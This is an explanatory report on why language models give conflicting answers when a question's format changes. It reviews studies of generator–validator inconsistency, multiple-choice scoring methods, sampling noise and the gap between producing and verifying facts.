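# Why language models give inconsistent answers when the form of the question changes

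## What does it mean for a model to give inconsistent answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Researchers have found many cases in which a model gives one answer to a question and a conflicting answer when asked for the same fact in another form. These cases conflict with how users tend to treat a model, as a source that either has a fact or lacks it.

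Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A user can ask for it in at least four ways:

- in free text: "What is the capital of France?"
- as multiple choice: the same question, followed by the options A. London, B. Paris, C. Jakarta
- as yes/no: "Is Paris the capital of France?"
- in reverse: "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

A prompt's question format is the form in which it requests an answer. An inconsistent model might write "Paris" in free text, pick option A, answer "no" to the yes/no question and fail to name France in the reversed one. Few current models would make these mistakes about Paris, but conflicts of this type do occur. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 and then called "7+8=15" false. Researchers have also studied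 the reversed question separately. They use the term "reversal curse" for the failure of a model that learned "A is B" to answer questions that need "B is A".

Li and colleagues also name two kinds of query. A generator query asks the model to produce an answer ("What is 7+8?"). A validator query asks the same model whether a given answer is correct ("7+8=15, true or false?"). Generator–validator inconsistency is disagreement between what the model produces and what it accepts as correct, regardless of which is right.

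### How a model produces an answer

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes this loop.

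Picking the token can involve chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and above zero it makes a weighted random draw (sampling). If "Paris" has a probability of 80% and "Lyon" 10%, greedy decoding writes "Paris" on every run, while sampling straight from those probabilities writes "Lyon" about one time in ten.

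The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The context is the text given to the model, plus whatever it has written so far in its reply. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) used fine-tuning to teach models invented facts, such as that something named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Afterwards, a model could name Hoibalbali as the cure even when its context didn't mention it, so the fact must have come from the weights.

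The weights form a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token in the context. A layer has two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can use "France" when it reaches the end of "the capital of France is". MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each token's numbers separately. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reviews research that places many factual associations in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, with attention heads helping to retrieve them.

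The model answers each of the four questions about Paris in a separate run, with the same weights but a different context. No step compares answers across runs, so they agree only if training happened to produce weights that make them agree.

### Three ways of reading an answer

Anyone who scores a model on multiple-choice questions has to decide what counts as its answer. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) describes three ways to determine it.

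The first-token method compares only the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the next token and picks the most probable letter. The option-likelihood method computes the probability of each whole option ("The correct answer is Paris") and picks the most probable one. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower. To compensate, some scoring programs divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens. The written-text method lets the model reply freely and then extracts its choice from the reply.

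Only the written-text method matches what a user sees. The other two need no random draw and, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* notes, they suit models fresh from pretraining, which could not always answer in a clean format. But they can record a different answer from the one the model would write. Hugging Face gives an example in which "Zygote" is a likelier next word than any of the four option letters. First-token scoring still awards the point if the right letter ranks highest among the four. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes the reply "A possible answer could be C", which first-token scoring records as A because that is the first word.

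These errors can be large. Hugging Face ran three scoring programs on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, scored 0.637 when it had to write the letter and 0.488 when the program compared the likelihoods of full options, though the prompts also differed slightly. Falcon-40B scored lower than LLaMA-65B under the first method and higher under the second. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first tokens with written replies in six models and found that the two disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7B-Chat. The models tested often opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", or declined to answer. Some apparent inconsistency therefore comes from the scoring method, and a reported rate of inconsistency is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers read the answers.

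### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Suppose a model produces an answer, and a validator query then asks it whether that answer is correct. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent: the check is at fault |
| **Answer is wrong** | Consistent and wrong: ignorance | Inconsistent: the answer is at fault |

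Both cells on the right show inconsistency. The lower left cell shows ignorance, where the model writes "Lyon" and then confirms "Lyon". Because the two replies agree, only someone who has the correct answer from another source can detect the error.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) provide figures for all four cells in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, 7,227 trivia questions and then showed it its own answers. It answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, then accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. These rates imply that roughly 74% of all its answers were right and accepted, 1.5% right and rejected, 17% wrong and accepted, and 8% wrong and rejected. Gemma was therefore consistently wrong nearly twice as often as it contradicted itself.

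A validator query draws on the same weights as the answer it checks, so if those weights hold a false association, or none, the check will often fail for the same reason. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this in six models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other five. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

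A habit of agreeing has the same effect, because a model that replied "true" to every validator query would never contradict itself, however little it knew. To guard against this, Li and colleagues sometimes ask the model for a deliberately wrong answer, which a consistent model must then reject. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) also guards against it, by pairing each true statement with a false one (Paris, then Berlin) and giving credit only if the model judges both correctly.

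So a high consistency score is weak evidence that a model is reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They found that the more consistent models reproduced more of a set of physician-validated medical mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. This is a correlation across only ten models, and it does not show that consistency causes errors. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

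The same caution applies when researchers compare two formats. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for the same facts in short single questions and in long five-part ones. In nearly every model, 73–78% of the facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both. However, all 16 models got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

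### Disagreement and the accuracy gap

The literature uses almost the same name for two different quantities. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses "generator-validator gap" for the discrepancy between a model's answer and its own verification of that answer. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, uses the phrase for a difference in ability that tends to widen as models improve. Models are often more accurate at verifying answers than at producing them, and Davidson and colleagues call this difference in ability the "generation-verification gap". This report uses "generator–validator inconsistency" for the disagreement and "generation–verification accuracy gap" for the difference between how often a model produces correct answers and how often it judges answers correctly.

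The four cells show how the two are related. Let *a* be the share of questions with a right answer that the model accepts, *b* right and rejected, *c* wrong and accepted, and *d* wrong and rejected. Then:

- accuracy when producing = *a* + *b*
- accuracy when checking = *a* + *d*
- accuracy gap = (*a* + *d*) − (*a* + *b*) = *d* − *b*
- inconsistency = *b* + *d*

Both kinds of contradiction increase the inconsistency, but they offset each other in the gap, as an example with ten questions shows. The right-hand column gives Gemma's figures for comparison.

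| | Ten-question example | Gemma 3 27B (Kumaran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted (*a*) | 5 | 74.0% |
| Right, rejected (*b*) | 2 | 1.5% |
| Wrong, accepted (*c*) | 1 | 16.7% |
| Wrong, rejected (*d*) | 2 | 7.8% |
| Accuracy when producing | 7 of 10 | 75.5% |
| Accuracy when checking | 7 of 10 | about 82% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | about 6 points |
| Inconsistency | 4 of 10 | about 9% |

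The model in the example is equally accurate at producing answers and at checking them, yet it contradicts itself on four questions out of ten. The two accuracy scores alone do not show this.

Real data show the same pattern when a model's answer is read in two ways. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Mistral 7B v0.1 scored 52.0% on its written replies and 51.2% on its first tokens, yet the two readings disagreed on 15.1% of questions. Lyu and colleagues found scores of 55.5% and 56.6% for LLaMA-2-70B-chat, but the two readings agreed on only 84.5% of questions. Some of this mismatch could come from differing guesses on questions the model could not answer, so Lyu and colleagues also compared only the correct answers. The overlap rose to 89.8%, which suggests that guessing probably accounts for part of the mismatch but not all of it.

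A model can show a large accuracy gap with no inconsistency, but only if someone else supplies the answers it checks. If it checks only its own answers, the gap can't exceed the inconsistency, because *d* − *b* can never exceed *b* + *d*. For example, a model that gets seven out of ten questions right and accepts all ten of its own answers has zero inconsistency. Suppose a tester then shows it the right answer to each question and, separately, the answer "Banana". If it accepts every right answer and rejects every "Banana", its checking accuracy is 100% and the gap is 30 points. The size of an accuracy gap thus depends partly on who chose the wrong answers. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

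When a question has many right answers, a model can give one of them a low probability without rejecting it. A model asked to name a French city has to divide its probability among dozens of them, so it may have only a 2% chance of writing "Nantes" even if it accepts Nantes as a correct answer. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a model as consistent if it gives some probability, however low, to every response its validator accepts and none to any other.

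### Telling a format effect from chance

Sampling can make a model give different answers to the same prompt, so a conflict between its free-text and yes/no answers may be due to chance alone.

Suppose a model's answer to a question amounts to "yes" with probability *p* in one format and *q* in another. Two answers in the first format differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two in the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One answer from each format will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This cross-format rate exceeds the average of the two within-format rates by (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when the format makes no difference. If *p* and *q* are both 0.6, answers conflict 48% of the time, both across formats and within each one. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, answers conflict 82% of the time across formats but 18% within each, so the format clearly has an effect.

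Researchers can account for the variation in a model's answers to an identical prompt by asking each version of a question several times, measuring how often the answers differ, and counting only the disagreement between versions that exceeds that level. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for rewordings in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, testing four models on three benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Answers differed more between wordings than within one wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

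Those tests changed only the wording, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) changed the format. It asked three OpenAI models whether one business model is better than another, as a yes/no question, on a five-point scale and as a probability from 0 to 100, 20 times each. GPT-4o-mini answered "No" almost every time in the yes/no format but leaned towards yes in the other two. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a regular split. However, the test covered only one proposition, and o4-mini answered it fairly consistently.

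How much noise to allow for depends on the task. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 of their tests five times each with identical prompts, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the most common verdict. Creative work is far less stable. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs explained 33.7% of the variation in how much the models produced, while differences between prompts explained only 4.2%. With one sample per prompt, a researcher could easily have mistaken differences between runs for differences between prompts.

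Setting the temperature to zero, known as greedy decoding, does not remove all the noise. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated greedy runs of one wording still differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, which they attributed to the systems that run the models. The usual explanation is rounding error in parallel arithmetic, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is incomplete, since a graphics chip that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical results every time. Greedy decoding also hides how close a decision was. If a model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" is 51% in one format and 49% in another, it has barely changed, but its greedy answer switches from "yes" on every run to "no" on every run.

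## How often do models reject their own answers?

The 7+8 case shows that a model can reject its own correct answer, but one example can't show how often this happens. Li and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in June 2023, testing three OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003) and one open model, Alpaca-30B. On average, the models were consistent in 60–79% of cases.

### The first measurements

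A model that approved every answer would look perfectly consistent, so Li and colleagues randomly varied which reply counts as consistent. In three of their six tasks, they asked the model for both a right answer and a deliberately wrong one. Given "What is 89541 − 9374?", the model might write 80167 as its right answer and 98815 as its wrong one. A validator query then shows it one of the two, and a consistent model must reply "true" to 80167 or "false" to 98815. In the other three tasks, the validator query offers two options in shuffled order. For example, a model that gave "Walter" as Bruce Willis's real first name and "John" as a misleading alternative must later pick "Walter", whether it appears as option A or B.

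The chance level is 50% under either method. Suppose a model ignores the answer it is checking and replies "true" with probability *v*. Each reply is the consistent one half the time, so the model is consistent with probability ½*v* + ½(1 − *v*) = ½. A model that always replies "true" therefore scores no better than random guessing.

The six tasks were:

- **Arithmetic:** addition and subtraction with numbers of up to five digits.
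- **Planning arithmetic:** changing one number in a sum such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 so that the total becomes, say, 52.
- **Conflicting instructions:** writing in line with a given persona when the assignment clashes with that persona's beliefs.
- **Trivia:** answering factual questions from memory.
- **Style:** rewriting a sentence to be, for example, more humorous.
- **Harmful questions:** giving a harmless reply to a question that invites a harmful one.

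The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs. The GPT models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to every question.

| | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Planning arithmetic | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Conflicting instructions | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
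| Style | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

Consistency varied widely around the averages. GPT-4 was consistent on about 95% of trivia questions but close to chance on conflicting instructions. Alpaca was close to chance on four of its six tasks.

Some of these failures don't involve contradicting a fact. In the paper's example of conflicting instructions, the model is told to write as a gun control advocate about the benefits of the Second Amendment. It writes in favour of gun rights, then attributes the text to a supporter of the Second Amendment. The attribution is correct, but the model ignored the persona when it wrote the text. GPT-4 averages lower than GPT-3.5 only because of this task. Without it, GPT-4 would average 81.8% and GPT-3.5 79.0%.

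A low consistency score on planning arithmetic may likewise mostly reflect that the model is bad at finding solutions. In the paper's example, a model proposes 4×7 + 3×11 to reach 52 and then rejects its own proposal. The rejection is correct, since the sum is 61, and the score rightly counts the case as inconsistent.

Part of Alpaca's inconsistency came from having to answer immediately. When the prompts had it write out its reasoning first, its consistency rose from 53.9% to 62.9% on arithmetic and from 50.2% to 71.2% on planning arithmetic.

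### Twelve tests on newer models

In 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig ran a broader test on ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large. They were interested in software that has a model review its own drafts, which only helps if the model applies the same standards when writing and reviewing.

Each test starts from a question in one of five existing benchmarks, which cover general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The model names the concept the question depends on, such as "Bayes' rule" or "opportunity cost". It then writes something that uses the concept and, in a separate query, judges what it wrote. This produced 3,951 test results on 491 concepts.

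There are three types of tests. In multiple-choice tests, the model rewrites a question so that a different option becomes correct, then solves the new version. For example, it might change "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of England?" and keep the same options. In rationale tests, it writes an answer with sound, flawed or incomplete reasoning, then assesses that reasoning. In ontological tests, it produces examples or properties of a concept, then checks them.

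These tests differ in how easily a model could pass by guessing. A random guess passes a yes/no test half the time, but picks the right option out of five only one time in five. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore correct each score for chance:

corrected score = (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Here *p* is the share of tests passed and *p*₀ is the share that guessing would pass. A corrected score of 1 means perfect consistency, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative score means worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 77% of the tests in which it had to choose "none of the above" from five options, so its corrected score is (0.77 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.71. The same 77% on a yes/no test would give only (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54. For the 2023 averages, the formula gives 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.52 for GPT-4 and 0.20 for Alpaca. Those figures come from different tasks, so they can't be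 used to judge whether newer models are more consistent.

The next table lists all twelve tests, with average corrected scores from the medical part of the study.

| Family | The model writes | To pass, it must then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A question whose original options are all wrong, plus "none of the above" | Choose "none of the above" | 0.47 |
| | A question whose right answer is now the option before the original one | Choose that option | 0.61 |
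| Rationale | A right answer with right reasoning | Confirm both | 0.78 |
| | A right answer with wrong reasoning | Notice the wrong reasoning | 0.72 |
| | A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Judge both wrong | 0.70 |
| | A right answer with incomplete reasoning | Notice the gap | −0.11 |
| Ontological | A valid example of the concept | Confirm that it is valid | 0.94 |
| | An invalid example | Confirm that it is invalid | 0.71 |
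| | An example and attributes it has | Confirm all the attributes | 0.71 |
| | An example and attributes, at least one of them false | Notice the mismatch | 0.91 |
| | A list of examples | Confirm them all | 0.71 |
| | A list of typical properties | Confirm them all | 0.78 |

Models almost always recognised their own valid examples, with a corrected score of 0.94 (a pass rate of 97%). They scored 0.47 on the "none of the above" test (a pass rate of about 58%). In the full set of benchmarks, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13 on that test, with a standard error of 0.16, so its result is indistinguishable from guessing.

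Ignorance of the original question can't explain these failures. When a benchmark used multiple choice, Mancoridis and Hitzig counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. But a model can fail the "none of the above" test either by writing a good question and then avoiding the unusual option, or by writing a bad question in which one of the original options is still right and then correctly choosing it. The researchers checked whether the models had followed instructions, and a manual review of 20 outputs found no clear violations. They deliberately didn't assess whether the content was correct, so the check doesn't show how many of the rewritten questions were faulty.

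The chance correction is also approximate because it assumes five options. But the prompt allows the model to add "none of the above" to a true/false question, and a guess among those three options would be right one time in three.

### The problem of "yes"

The other ten tests have a more serious weakness, which is that the consistent reply is always "yes". Even the test on invalid examples asks "Is the following text an invalid example?" A model that replied "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on all ten. Li and colleagues had removed this flaw in 2023. Correcting for chance does not help, because the formula assumes that a guessing model replies "yes" and "no" equally often.

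The tests can detect a model that approves of all its own work, because five of the ten ask the model to confirm that something is wrong or incomplete. Such a model would reply "no" to those five and "yes" to the rest, and its corrected scores would average zero. But the tests can't detect a model that simply favours the word "yes". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

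Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirmed its own lists of true attributes only 39% of the time, but it reported a mismatch every time it had deliberately included a false attribute. A model that rejected every list would also report all of those mismatches, so neither score means much without the other.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Mancoridis and other co-authors, avoided the problem by asking models for either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. The models were then asked in both cases whether the text was an example, so the consistent answer was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". Inconsistency scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, where 0 means no inconsistency and 1 means no better than chance. Since a model answering at chance would contradict itself half the time, these scores correspond to contradictions in 1–32% of cases.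 The models were older, but the figures are easier to interpret.

### Do more consistent models make more mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig found their link between consistency and medical mistakes using a collection of mistakes described in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025). One model played a patient, another played a doctor, and two further model instances looked for errors in the conversations. Each error became a short scenario that could be put to any model, and medical experts then validated the mistakes. In one scenario, a patient with heart disease describes chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety at length and recommends emergency care only if symptoms get worse. The experts judged that it should have given urgent safety instructions straight away.

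The analysis covers 215 such mistakes and 49 medical concepts. For each model and concept, Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of known mistakes that the model repeated. They estimated how that share varies with the model's consistency, holding constant its accuracy on medical exam questions about the same concept. A consistency score 0.1 higher goes with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (the estimated coefficient is 1.116 on the log-odds scale). They call this the "consistency dilemma" because consistency is useful in a model that reviews its own work but seems to come with more errors.

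The 12% estimate is very uncertain. Results from the same model tend to resemble each other, as do results for the same concept. Once the analysis allows for both, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 24%. The figure of 440 combinations of model and concept overstates the amount of evidence, because the comparison that matters is between models, and there may be only nine of them. According to one appendix, Gemini 3 Pro Preview dropped out of the clinical analysis when its access point closed, but the count in another is still ten. Nine models and 49 concepts would give 441 combinations, only one more than the 440 reported. Several of the models also come from the same developer and probably share training data and methods, so they are not fully independent.

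The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant under the stricter calculation (*p* = 0.24). Mancoridis and Hitzig consider the link meaningful because many of the clinical mistakes are omissions. But the association is the opposite of what one might expect, because a model passes this test by noticing that its reasoning is incomplete, and a model that is good at noticing gaps would probably leave fewer of them in its medical advice.

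With so few models, any trait that happens to be more common among the consistent ones could produce the association. One possibility, which nobody has tested, is a tendency to say "yes". This would raise a model's score on ten of the twelve tests, and might also make the model more likely to accept a patient's own explanation, such as anxiety.

The association could also partly reflect how the mistakes were chosen. Each scenario in the collection was first tried on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models that Mancoridis and Hitzig compared. If scenarios were kept because those two models failed them, the collection would overstate how error-prone the two are compared with the rest, and would miss mistakes that only other models make.

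If consistency caused mistakes, the link should also hold within each model, but the within-model coefficient is only 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334. The evidence suggests that a buyer choosing between these models could not assume the more consistent one was safer. It gives no reason to think that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

Comparing questions rather than models gives the opposite result. In Li and colleagues' trivia task, answers that passed the consistency check were right about 10 percentage points more often than those that failed. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report a much larger study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and measured how much the answers agreed. They did not ask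 the models to check their own answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency (0.8 or more) | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Low consistency was a useful warning sign in this study, since an inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong. But 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent, because most answers were. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. A second model is only a partial safeguard, because the two models shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their errors were independent.

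### Tests on later models

The closest later test, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), uses visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 each wrote the rule as a computer program. In separate queries, each model also judged whether new pairs followed the rule, invented a pair of its own and worked backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. The researchers could then run the program to check whether it agreed with the model's other answers.

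When the program and the other answer were both correct, they agreed 99.1% of the time. When the program was correct and the other answer was wrong, they agreed only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. However, the 21.1% does not measure how often models contradict themselves, because it covers only cases where the other answer was wrong, and a correct program will normally disagree with a wrong answer. The low agreement does show that most of these mistakes did not come from consistently applying a misunderstood rule.

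Error rates on individual judgments give a rough idea of how often models reject their own answers, although they include puzzles for which the model's program was wrong. On the public set of puzzles, GPT-5.4 misjudged 2–8% of pairs, depending on how the researchers made them, while MiniMax M2.5 misjudged 4–40%. Pairs based on real human errors were among the hardest to judge.

Some of the disagreement is chance. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles that it had previously passed in all five forms of the test. Testing each form once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating a single form five times exposed at least one in 20.2%. Changing the form therefore raised the share of trials with a failure by only about five percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 10.5), and repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures.

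All five models came out before mid-2026. No one appears to have published a test of this kind on models released since, so how often they reject their own answers is unknown.

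## Are models better at producing answers or at checking them?

Two papers appear to give opposite answers, but they measure different things. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people and reported that models are better at writing than at understanding what they write. Davidson and colleagues (2026) compared a model's score at one task with its own score at another, and reported that models verify facts more reliably than they produce them.

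### Models compared with people

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. In one form of each task, the model wrote a response and paid workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to pick the right response from a list. Workers also did the picking task, and they judged the human-written reference answers as they did the model's.

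The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as a model will understand more than the model does. With *g* for the writing score, *u* for the understanding score and *t* for the task:

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

Here ε is a margin large enough to matter. In practice, a dataset counted as support if a model at least matched people at writing but did worse than them at picking. This happened on 10 of the 13 datasets for at least one of the two models, and on 7 for both.

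A model can therefore fit the paradox even if it is better at picking than at producing. In the study's image tests, for example, the image generator Midjourney satisfied 63–85% of text prompts, depending on the dataset. Separate models chose which of two images matched a prompt, and the best was right 85–88% of the time. That is higher than Midjourney's score, although guessing would give 50%. West and colleagues still count the result as support for the paradox, because people chose correctly 93–100% of the time and the average person presumably can't draw as well as Midjourney.

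Scores for picking the right answer depended heavily on what the wrong options were. When the wrong summaries of an article came from unrelated articles, GPT-4 picked the right one every time. For a harder version, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the article with others from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered text. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people remained accurate. Style may explain part of this drop, because a person had written the right summary and GPT-4 the wrong one, and in another part of the study human workers often preferred GPT-4's writing.

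In a second experiment, the models wrote a text and then often made errors when answering questions about it. People did better on the same questions, but West and colleagues only assumed that people could answer questions about their own writing. Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" before one of them, Bob, draws a two-storey house. It then said that Bob sketched the house once, which the researchers marked as wrong.

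The opposite pattern appears in an appendix, for writing under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its text met the constraint than at writing text that did.

Two papers found further weaknesses in checking. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example like the 7+8 case, in which GPT-4 misjudges its own correct answer. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had a model write several answers to a question, then compared the one it picked as best with one chosen at random. It reports that models struggle to tell their own answers apart. However, the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which tends to produce similar answers and so leaves less to gain from choosing well.

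### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning models on 150 invented facts, like the Hoibalbali cure, with ten differently worded sentences about each. They used four families of open models at two sizes each: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). The training text contained only statements, so the models were never trained to answer the test questions. To limit the effect of any tendency to agree, the researchers worded each validator query in two ways, asking once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect.

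In the first phase, when the models learned the facts, all eight learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At some points a model verified facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

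In the second phase, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off. The plateau was higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In the third phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and trained the models again. The models then produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the new sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and that real updates rarely include one either. For example, a news report that names a new prime minister may not mention the previous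 one.

Accepting both answers is a contradiction only if the question has a single right answer. A disease can have two cures, and one of the paper's training sentences is "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". A model that later learned of a second cure could reasonably accept both.

The wrong answers in these tests may also have been easy to reject. The examples in the paper's appendix pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria, because it's unclear whether an invented drug would cure another invented disease. A model could pass by recognising which names had appeared together. That knowledge would still be useful, but it might not be enough to reject a wrong answer closer to the right one.

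### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, testing three sizes of each. They used closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They chose these three kinds of fact because the media write a lot about share prices, less about individual basketball games and very little about old lottery draws. For each fact, a model had to produce the value, accept the right value and reject an altered one. Altered prices were up to 2% off, altered scores were up to ten points off, and altered draws had two of the five main numbers changed.

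The results followed the order seen in training. Models could neither produce nor verify the least covered facts. With more coverage they could verify the answer but often not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Older events generally fell into the earlier stages, and lottery numbers never fully reached the last stage. The researchers inferred coverage from the topic and year instead of measuring it, so this is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments. The pattern could still explain why an earlier study they cite found no gap between producing and verifying answers on Natural Questions, a set of common factual questions, since models may have seen those facts often enough to do both.

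The next table gives averages over the three datasets. Both families were set to low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model writes before it answers. The last column is the share of right answers a model accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

| | Produces the right answer | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accuracy when checking | Accepts right minus accepts wrong |
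|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 73% | 46 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 63% | 25 points |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | 39% | −22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 83% | 65 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 82% | 64 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 67% | 34 points |

Every model scores higher at checking answers than at producing them, and the gap is largest in the smallest model of each family. But a yes/no question is far easier to guess than a share price. A model that knows 45% of the facts and guesses the rest will produce the right answer about 45% of the time. When it checks answers, it will get that 45% right plus half of the remaining 55%, for a total of 72.5%, which is close to GPT 5.4's score of 73%.

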